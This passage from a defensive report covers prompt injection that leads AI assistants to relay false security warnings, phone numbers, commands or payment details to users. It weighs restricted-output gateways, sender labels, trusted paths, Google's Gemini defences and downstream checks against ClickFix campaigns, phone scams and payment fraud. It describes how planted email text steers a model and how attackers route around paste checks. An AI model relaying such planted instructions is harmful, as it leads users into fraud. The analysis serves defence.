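- The programming assistant fixes faults in software. The quarantined model turns a bug report into a category of fault and a list of files and line numbers.

| Assistant | Tasks completed, free text | Tasks completed, restricted | Attacks succeeding, free text | Attacks succeeding, restricted |
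|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Programming | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

Jacob and colleagues tried only one planted text per assistant, but the zeros come mainly from the design, because a score of 7 can't contain an instruction for a model.

The restriction protects the assistant that holds the tools. Jacob and colleagues don't apply it to what the user reads, and they say the user can safely read a free-text email summary from the quarantined model. But the summary can contain a false warning, as in Willison's design.

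To protect the reader, the gateway has to put the same kind of limit on the reply. Some types that are safe for a model are unsafe for a person. A whole number can't give a model an order, but it can be a phone number or a bank account. Each field therefore needs a narrow range. For the bookkeeper's email, the reply might be a form like this:

| Field | Possible contents |
|---|---|
| Sender | A name from the bookkeeper's address book, or "unknown sender" |
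| Kind of message | Invoice, meeting, newsletter, personal or other |
| Date due | A day in the next year, or none |
| Asks to change payment details | Yes or no |

Ordinary software fills in the first field, because attackers choose their own display names and could put a phone number there. The other three fields allow 5 × 366 × 2 = 3,660 different answers, while there are ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, so the form can't convey a phone number, whatever the email makes the model do.

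The form can still mislead. A planted instruction could make the model answer "no" to the last question, or call an invoice a newsletter so that nobody pays it. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent deception that stays within the permitted answers. Combining several sources helps. If four reviews score a product 7, 8, 8 and 9 and a malicious one scores it 0, the median is still 8. This doesn't protect the bookkeeper, because an email has only one author.

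A form also loses most of what people want from a summary. The bookkeeper learns that a supplier has sent an invoice and wants to change its payment details, but not why. A customer's complaint becomes "personal" or "other". With the restriction, the programming assistant completed about a third fewer tasks, which Jacob and colleagues attribute to the importance of natural language in describing a fault. Scheduling performance didn't drop, because a meeting time fits in a field. Some emails fit in a form and others don't, so an assistant could use the form for strangers' mail and write free-text summaries of mail from people the user already corresponds with, though an attacker who hijacked a correspondent's mailbox would get around that.

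### Putting the sender's name on the sender's words

A less drastic measure is to keep the text but show where it came from. Figueroa recommends that Google visually separate AI-generated text from quoted source material and let users ask why a line is in the summary.

The model can't reliably attribute sentences to the sender by itself, because an attacker can plant an instruction to present a false warning as Google's. The gateway or the mail program has to add the attribution, which it can do without understanding the text. It gives the model one email at a time, puts the output in a box and writes the sender's address above it. A false warning then appears under the address of the person who sent it. Handling each email separately matters because, in HiddenLayer's test, a planted document changed the summary of another document.

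Separate boxes rule out some useful replies. An assistant that merges ten emails into one summary of a project can't attribute each sentence to a sender unless it quotes the emails directly. A box also gives little protection when the sender's name is false or a fraudster writes from a supplier's real account.

People may also see the origin and do nothing about it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a detailed form of labelling with 26 researchers working with AI-written answers about scientific papers. The system compared each claim in an answer with the evidence in the source. Participants trusted the answers less than they did with ordinary citations, but they edited the text in much the same way. Time pressure, a slow system and a complicated display kept them from using the information. A sender's address above a warning is much easier to take in and might work better, but the result suggests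 that lower trust may not lead to more careful behaviour.

### A place that generated text can't reach

Labelling the sender's words doesn't show the user how to recognise a genuine message from the system. The classical solution is a trusted path, a channel that assures the user that a message comes from the system and not an imitation. The best-known example is the Ctrl+Alt+Delete that some versions of Windows require before login. Windows handles that key combination itself and ordinary programs can't intercept it, so a fake login screen can't respond to it.

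A mathematical argument shows why better wording can't provide this. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three things that people call provenance: what a text says about its own origin, the position it occupies in the conversation, and an origin that somebody has verified outside the text. Let Q₁ be the probability distribution of the messages that the real system produces, and Q₀ that of the messages an impostor produces. If both are equally likely to be the author, even the best possible judge makes mistakes at the rate

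P(error) = ½ (1 − TV(Q₁, Q₀))

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of messages. An impostor who can copy the system's messages exactly makes the distance 0, and the judge might as well toss a coin. If the system attaches a code made with a secret key, and software checks it outside the text, the impostor can't copy the message. The distance is then close to 1 and the error close to 0.

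The paper is about models that read a conversation, but the formula applies equally to a person reading a screen. People can't check cryptographic codes in their heads, so they need to see the result of the check in a place where an impostor can't write, such as a browser's address bar. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026), which designs safeguards for agents that operate a computer through its screen, separates the program's own interface from the content it displays. It treats the address bar as trusted because no website can write into it.

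A chat window blurs that division. The assistant's replies fill most of it, under the vendor's name, and can include headings, bold type, warning symbols and tables, so they can reproduce most of a genuine security alert's appearance. Some products let generated code fill a whole page, which is how attackers built the false outage notice on ChatGPT's website. A spoken assistant has no such division, since everything comes in the same voice.

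A vendor could still build a trusted path by showing security alerts only outside the conversation, for example in the account settings or in a strip that no reply can cover. The gateway could then treat any reply written as if from the vendor about the user's account as suspect, and either remove it or show it under the sender's name. The gateway would need a language model to recognise such replies, so it would miss some.

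The weakest part is the user's knowledge, because someone who has never seen a genuine alert won't know that a false one is in the wrong place. Figueroa therefore recommends teaching people that Gemini's summaries are not authoritative security alerts. This is sound advice, but people who follow it have to distrust a message in a Google product, even though Google would know if their password had been stolen. Dave Gaudreau believed Meta AI for much the same reason.

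### What Google says it does for Gemini

Google has published more about its defences against planted instructions than most vendors have. Its *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes five defences that surround the model. The table's last column is an inference about how each would affect a summary containing a false warning and a phone number.

| Defence | What Google says it does | Likely effect on the false warning |
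|---|---|---|
| Content classifiers | Find malicious instructions in emails and files and exclude them | Stop it if they recognise the instruction |
| Security reminders in the prompt | Tell the model to keep to the user's task | Make the model less likely to repeat it |
| Link and image checks | Block outside images and replace unsafe links with "suspicious link removed" | None, because a phone number isn't a link |
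| User confirmation | Asks before risky actions, such as deleting a calendar event | None, because Gemini takes no action |
| Security notices | Tell users when a defence has stopped something | None if the other defences missed it |

According to Google's help page for administrators, if some of the emails in a request look suspicious, Google leaves them out of the summary and displays "Some content was excluded for security reasons". If all of them look suspicious, or if the conversation itself contains an injection, the user sees "A security risk was identified and blocked", and Gemini may give no answer.

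Excluding a whole email is safer than trying to remove the malicious sentence, because none of the attacker's text reaches the model. But this also excludes genuine mail that looks suspicious, such as a security team's discussion of these attacks. Exclusion also lets an attacker who can add text to a shared document stop Gemini from summarising it.

The notices are useful only if users can tell them from imitations. Each is one short sentence, and an attacker could make Gemini write the same sentence followed by a phone number. In Google's illustration, the genuine notice is a yellow banner with a link to a help page, which sets it apart from the reply if the user knows what to look for.

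Google's later statements describe faster repairs. Gavish explains that a central policy engine lets engineers block a new attack by changing a configuration, for example by adding a text pattern that matches the attack, while they retrain the slower machine-learning defences. Google also generates variants of each new attack to train and test on. A text pattern blocks wording an attacker has already used, so it works better against a bulk campaign than against an attacker who is still trying alternatives.

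Lidzborski was much more sceptical about filters in a talk a month earlier. According to the talk's summary, reactive filtering is a losing game, and word lists, trained classifiers and AI judges all fail against attackers who rephrase. Yet classifiers are central to Google's public accounts of its defences. The two positions are compatible if classifiers only reduce the number of attacks and other layers limit the damage from the rest. But most of those layers control tool calls, links and images. Against a false warning in plain text, Google describes little besides the classifiers, the reminders and the model's own training. It is also unclear from the summary which of Lidzborski's proposals Gemini already uses, and the emoji trick still worked on Gemini two months before his talk.

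Neither of Google's security posts reports how often attacks succeed. The 2025 post says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, but that figure is for unwanted mail in general, not planted instructions. The 75% increase in the 2026 post is in the amount of test data Google generates. Google does run the right kind of test, simulating attacks on Gmail, Docs and other products with a given defence on and then off, and comparing the results. Lidzborski adds that each attack has to run many times, because one that fails nine times may work on the tenth. Publishing those comparisons for attacks that only add a sentence to a summary would show how much of the problem the classifiers solve.

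## Can the act be stopped after the user has been persuaded?

The act can often be stopped, because most of these acts end in another computer system. A pasted command reaches an operating system, a payment reaches a bank and a password reaches a login page. Each system can check the act regardless of what persuaded the user. A terminal that blocks a harmful command works equally well against a false summary, a shared conversation and a fake CAPTCHA (a test to prove that a visitor is human). Such checks also cover attacks that never pass through the victim's gateway. They reduce the last factor in the four-step chain, P(not stopped | read, relay, act).

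### Commands

In macOS 26.4, released in March 2026, Apple added a check on commands pasted into Terminal. Apple's *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script* describes two alerts. The first, "Possible malware, Paste blocked", appears when someone who rarely uses Terminal pastes a command copied from a website, a chat agent, or an email or messaging app. The user can override it by clicking "Paste Anyway". The second appears when macOS recognises known malware in the command, and MacRumors' *Apple Details Terminal Anti-Scam Warning in macOS* (2026) notes that the user cannot override it.

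*No Paste for You!* (Wardle, 2026) analyzes the mechanism macOS uses to check pastes. When a user pastes, the clipboard service sends macOS's security framework an event containing the text and the names of the source and receiving apps. XProtect, Apple's built-in malware protection, then decides whether to allow the paste based on both where the text came from and what it contains. The mechanism is a small reference monitor for the clipboard.

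According to Apple, the first alert depends on the user's habits and the source of the text, so it can also appear for a genuine installation command. An attacker can tell the victim in advance that the Mac will show a routine warning and that they should click "Paste Anyway". Some people would probably click, since Lit and colleagues' participants followed security advice they distrusted. Regular Terminal users don't get the first alert, so programmers are interrupted less often but have only the malware check to protect them. The experts in HAT-Lab were no better than others at noticing attacks.

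A paste check also misses commands that the victim doesn't paste. LayerX's page required the victim to type them. *ClickFix technique uses Script Editor instead of Terminal on macOS* (Xhaflaire, 2026), published about two weeks after macOS 26.4 appeared, describes a fake Apple page about freeing disk space. Clicking its "Execute" button prompted the browser to open Script Editor, a program included with macOS, with the attacker's script already filled in. The victim only had to allow this and run the script. macOS 26.4 shows a separate warning there about a script from an unidentified developer. The timing suggests that the attackers were avoiding Apple's new check but doesn't prove it, since criminals had used Script Editor before.

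Windows Terminal warns users who paste text containing a line break, but *Attack Techniques* (2024) points out that the warning helps only people who already suspect they might be under attack. In an analysis of ClickFix campaigns up to June 2025, Microsoft suggests that these warnings may have deterred some people targeted by the early lures. Attackers then switched to the Run dialog, a small box that starts programs and that most people never use.

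The Run dialog accepts at most 259 characters, which limits what a pasted command can do by itself. Some attackers get around this by going back to the terminal. *Microsoft warns ClickFix attacks targeting Windows Terminal* (TechRadar) reports a widespread campaign of this kind from February 2026, and *TerminalFix campaign deploys a reverse tunnel through multistage intrusion* (Patil, Natarajan and Raghavan, 2026) describes another from August. Others deliver the harmful script in advance. *ClickFix Attack Hides VBScript Payload in Browser Cache* (Infosecurity Magazine) describes hacked websites that, in October 2026, stored a script disguised as an image in visitors' browser caches, so the pasted command only had to find and run it.

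A company can go further than a warning, because most of its employees never need these tools. The available restrictions include:

- removing the Run dialog through Group Policy, the central settings for a company's Windows computers
- using application control, which allows only approved programs and scripts, to stop the Run dialog from starting tools such as PowerShell (Windows' scripting program)
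- limiting PowerShell to a mode in which commands such as downloads don't work
- restricting Terminal on company Macs
- preventing websites from writing to the clipboard

IT Brew's *The technical controls that stop a ClickFix* collects several of these controls from security practitioners. The clipboard restriction works against a fake CAPTCHA, which puts the command on the clipboard without showing it. It does little against a relayed instruction, because the user deliberately copies the command from the assistant's reply. Application control is the most useful of the controls listed because it also covers typed commands, but someone has to approve every legitimate program, and programmers need many of the tools it would block. Microsoft also recommends PowerShell execution policies, which restrict unsigned scripts, but the malware in the October campaign bypassed the policy when it ran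 its PowerShell script.

Endpoint detection software acts even later, by watching what programs do on a computer and stopping suspicious behaviour. In early 2025 Microsoft found that users were running ClickFix commands on thousands of devices a month that had this software. Microsoft doesn't report on how many other devices the software stopped the attack, so this isn't a failure rate. Its researchers then collected disguised commands from the history that Windows keeps of the Run dialog, extracted the web addresses in them and blocked those addresses. A short command usually has to download the real malware, so blocking the address makes the command harmless. With the browser-cache trick, the first script is already on the computer, but it still has to contact the attacker's servers for the later stages.

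The newest check acts before the user pastes the command. According to Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026), published on 17 November, its Defender antivirus now monitors the clipboard for malicious commands copied from web content and clears them. The clearing was due to reach every device running Defender Antivirus by the end of the year. It doesn't depend on which program the victim would have pasted into, which matters because attackers switch between Terminal, the Run dialog and others. Defender still has to recognise the command as malicious, so one disguised in a new way may get through. Microsoft mentions only web content, so a command copied from an assistant's desktop app may not be covered.

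There are no published results yet for the Mac alert or the Windows clipboard monitor. The older controls did not stop ClickFix from growing. Microsoft says ClickFix accounted for 12.8% of the intrusions that Defender observed between June 2025 and June 2026, and reports a 23-fold rise in its volume from December to May. IT Brew reports that ClickFix detections by the security company ESET only roughly doubled from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. Each company counts what its own products detect, so the exact growth is uncertain, but both report an increase.

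Gatekeeper checks downloaded programs but not pasted commands, so attackers have a good reason to ask the user to run a command instead of installing a program. Checks on downloads are weaker when the malware comes with a genuine program, as in the campaign that used fake download sites for hardware utilities.

### Phone calls

A phone can check who is calling, what the two people say and what the user does during the call. Much of the available protection applies to incoming calls. Apple's call screening, for example, asks unknown callers for their name and reason for calling before the phone rings, but it doesn't protect a user who dials the number in a false security alert. A verified directory on the phone would have the same gap as one at the gateway, because the attacker doesn't have to name a real company.

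Google's Scam Detection, available on its Pixel phones, uses a small language model on the phone to look for patterns typical of fraud and warn the user during the call. The audio doesn't have to leave the phone, which reduces the risk to privacy. Accuracy is a harder problem, because a scam call can closely resemble a legitimate one. A real cruise line would also have quoted Alex Rivlin a price and asked for his card details. A demand for gift cards or a one-time login code is a much clearer sign of fraud.

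Software can restrict what the user does during a call without understanding the conversation. Android 16, released in 2025, has several such restrictions for calls with someone outside the user's contacts. During these calls, the user can't install an app from outside the official store for the first time, or give an app accessibility permission, which lets it read the screen and press buttons. Google has also tested a warning in the UK that appears when someone opens a participating banking app while sharing their screen on such a call. The user has to wait 30 seconds before continuing, which gives them time to think without the caller's instructions.

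These rules are easy to verify, but a fraudster can plan around them. The caller can ask the victim to save the number as a contact, or to hang up, install the app and ring back. Remote-control programs are also legitimate tools, and official stores carry some of them. The phone's restrictions don't cover other devices, so the bookkeeper might call from a mobile phone and install the program on an office computer, which has no information about the call. Linking the two devices would close that gap but would require giving the computer data on when its owner is on the phone, and with whom.

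### Payments

A bank can check the payee's name, delay the payment or refund it afterwards. In a name check, which the UK calls Confirmation of Payee, the payer's bank asks the payee's bank whether the name the payer typed matches the one on the account. The payer is then told whether the names match, nearly match or don't match, and can usually pay even if they don't. Banks in the euro area have had to offer such a check since October 2025, though business customers can opt out for payments they submit in batches.

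The check would stop a simple version of the bookkeeper's case, in which the false summary gives the supplier's real name with the attacker's account number. But the attacker also controls the name in the summary. The summary could say that the supplier now collects payments through a finance company, and give the name on the attacker's account. The bookkeeper would type that name and the bank would confirm it. The check shows who holds the account, but not whether the supplier wants the money sent there.

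The effect of name checks on fraud is hard to isolate. The UK's largest banks introduced them in 2020. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, recorded about £421 million in losses that year from authorised push payment fraud, in which the victim sends the money themselves, and £583 million in 2021. The checks didn't prevent this large rise, but losses might have been higher without them, and the pandemic had moved much of people's spending online. The figures also include frauds in which the victim willingly pays a named stranger, which a name check can't detect.

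A delay gives the bank or payer time to find out more. Since October 2024, UK law has allowed banks to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The bookkeeper might not hear from the real supplier for weeks, so the delay helps only if somebody rings the supplier in the meantime, on a number the company already had. A company can build that call into its payment system by blocking payments to changed bank details until a second employee confirms it was made, so that employee has information from outside the summary.

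Reimbursement compensates the victim, but the fraudster may still get the money. Under UK rules that took effect on 7 October 2024, banks must refund most victims of authorised push payment fraud, up to £85,000 per claim, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. This gives the receiving bank a reason to find accounts that fraudsters use. In the first three months, victims got back 86% of the money lost in cases covered by the rules, according to the Payment Systems Regulator. This figure doesn't show whether the rules prevented fraud. UK Finance counted 20% fewer cases in 2024 than in 2023, with only 2% less money lost, but the refund rules applied for less than three months of 2024.

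The rules cover consumers, very small businesses and small charities paying other UK accounts, so a bookkeeper at a larger company would get no refund under them. Card payments such as Rivlin's have separate dispute procedures. Cryptocurrency transfers are usually irreversible, so a check before the money leaves matters more. Dave Gaudreau's bank made such a check when it blocked the Bitcoin purchase.

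### Passwords

A fraudster can use a password because it works for anyone who knows it. A passkey removes that possibility. When the user creates one, their device generates two linked numbers, a private key k that the device or its password manager keeps, and a public key that goes to the website. At each login:

1. The website sends a random number c, which it uses only once.
2. The browser adds the address d of the site that is actually open.
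3. The user unlocks the device with a fingerprint, face or PIN, and the device computes a signature s = Sign(k, c, d).
4. The website uses the public key to check that s fits both c and its own address.

The user never learns k and so can't read it out over the phone or type it into a false login page. If an imitation of Google's site requests a login, the browser gives the device the imitation's address, and the device finds no passkey for it. A captured signature is useless for a later login because the website will send a different c. Passkeys would have made the attacks that ended in a false password page much less useful. WithSecure's attack on Gemini would have had no one-time login code to steal from an account that didn't use such codes.

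Most accounts, though, have another way to log in for people who lose their devices. If the website still accepts a password or emails a recovery code, the attacker will ask for that instead. A company gets the full protection only if it removes these alternatives or makes recovery just as strict.

A passkey also doesn't protect a computer that is already infected. Microsoft reports that AMOS and similar programs steal the Mac's login password, as well as session cookies, the files that keep a browser logged in. An attacker with such a cookie may not need to log in. Stolen card numbers can also be reused.

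### Offering the step as a tool

Another approach is for the assistant to stop asking users to do anything consequential by hand and to offer each such step as a tool call instead. Its maker tells users that a genuine assistant will never ask them to run a command, call a number or pay an account themselves. The bookkeeper's assistant might have a payment tool that accepts only a supplier from the company's list, an invoice number and an amount. The gateway fetches the account number from the list, displays it on a button and sends the payment if the bookkeeper approves. A tool for phone calls would accept a company's name and look up the number in a verified directory.

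The user then cannot enter the attacker's new account number, because the tool has no field for it. The gateway also logs each payment.

The design also makes attacks easier to filter out, because fewer legitimate replies tell the user to do something by hand. Suppose that out of one million replies, 10,000 give such instructions for good reasons and ten give them because of an attack. About one in 1,000 of these instructions is then malicious. If tools replace all but 100 of the legitimate ones, one in eleven is malicious. A filter on replies could remove all 110 remaining instructions with little harm to users, whereas removing the original 10,010 would make the assistant much less useful.

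Without such a filter, an attacker can get around the rule, because it only describes what the assistant does when it works properly, and a relayed instruction means that it isn't. Nothing in the output channel prevents the model from writing that the payment tool is down for maintenance and that the invoice is due today. The attacker's text may even cite the rule and claim that this is the one exception. Similarly, some bank customers still give their PIN to callers, although banks have long said they will never ask for it.

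The rule therefore protects only users who know it, remember it at the right moment and believe it over the text on the screen. In an invented example where 40% of users remember it and half of those refuse to act, the number of victims falls by 20%. There appears to be no published test of such a rule for AI assistants. The rule also works badly for general-purpose assistants, since people often ask them for commands to type or places to call. A company could apply it more easily to an assistant that only handles invoices. It has no effect on a shared conversation or a malicious custom GPT, because the attacker decides which promises appear on the page.

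New tools also give attackers new targets. Once an assistant has a payment tool, it can make fraudulent payments, and preventing them depends on the gateway's list and on whoever is allowed to edit it.

### Could the gateway warn the terminal or the bank?

The gateway often has information that these other systems lack. It may have recorded that a reply came from a summary of a stranger's email, while the terminal receives only a command and the bank only an account number. If the gateway could pass on its integrity label, the terminal could refuse the command, and the bank could ask the customer something more specific than "Are you sure?"

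For a command, this would take three additions:

1. The gateway sends the label to the app that displays the reply.
2. When the user copies text, the app puts the label on the clipboard with it. Clipboards can already hold several versions of one item, such as plain and formatted text, so the label could travel as another.
3. The operating system reads the label when the user pastes and applies a rule, for example that no text from an outsider's email may enter a terminal.

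The label needs a digital signature or protection by the operating system. Otherwise, a malicious web page could mark its own command as trusted. A missing label must not count as a sign of safety, because the label is lost when someone retypes the command or photographs the screen. macOS already puts a similar mark on downloaded files and checks marked files before they run. In a campaign that Microsoft analysed, the pasted command used the password it had just stolen to remove that mark. A label on a command should therefore take effect before the command runs.

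Apple has built part of this. The paste event that Wardle reconstructed includes the source app, so it can show that the text came from Safari, but not the more important fact that an assistant in Safari had just read a stranger's email. Only programs with a private permission from Apple can receive the event, so neither a gateway nor an independent security tool can use it. Wardle's own tool, BlockBlock, has to watch for the paste keyboard shortcut instead. Microsoft's clipboard monitor likewise combines the text's source with its content, inside one company's product.

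A bank payment is harder to stop, because the customer usually types the account number into the bank's own website or app. The gateway could tell the bank which account numbers the customer had seen in untrusted text, but the bank would then learn that the customer uses an assistant, and something about their mail. If instead the bank checked each payment with the gateway, the gateway's operator would learn whom the customer pays.

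Replacing each account number with a scrambled code, or hash, wouldn't hide it. A UK sort code and account number have 14 digits in total, so a computer testing ten billion combinations a second could try all 10¹⁴ in under three hours. Cryptographic methods let two parties find matching entries without revealing the rest of their lists, but the banks and assistant makers would have to agree on one. A simpler design keeps the list on the user's phone. The banking app checks whether the number has recently appeared in an assistant's summary of outside text, and receives only a yes or no. Even that answer reveals some information, and the design fails if the user reads the summary on a different device.

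The warning would also appear on many honest payments, because suppliers normally send their bank details by email. Suppose a company adds 900 new payees in a year from emailed details that the assistant has summarised, and two of them are fraudulent. The company would see 900 warnings, only two of them for fraudulent payees. The bank would have to combine the warning with other signs of fraud, such as a change to an existing supplier's details. The warning is more useful for commands, since few people have a good reason to run a command from a stranger's email.

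No public system appears to carry an assistant's integrity label to another company's terminal or to a bank. The clipboard version requires the makers of the assistant and the operating system to cooperate, but it doesn't require new research. Microsoft, Google and Apple each make both, so they could start without an outside standard.

The table lists the checks for each act. A false assurance that something is safe has no row because it involves no other system until the user does one of the listed acts.

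| Act | System it reaches | Available check | Who runs it | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running a command | Operating system | Paste warnings, clipboard monitoring, application control, endpoint detection | Apple, Microsoft, the employer | Typed commands, new disguises, users who override a warning |
| Installing software | Operating system or app store | Signature and malware checks, blocks during calls | Apple, Google, Microsoft, the employer | Legitimate remote-control tools, malware bundled with real programs |
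| Calling a number | Phone and phone network | Scam detection, limits on installing apps and sharing the screen | Google, Apple, phone companies | Ordinary-sounding calls, acts on a second device |
| Sending money | Bank or card company | Name checks, delays, calls to a known number, refunds | Banks, the employer | Accounts in the name the attacker supplied, irreversible transfers |
| Giving up a password | Login page | Passkeys | The website and the user's device | Recovery codes, the computer's own password, stolen session cookies |
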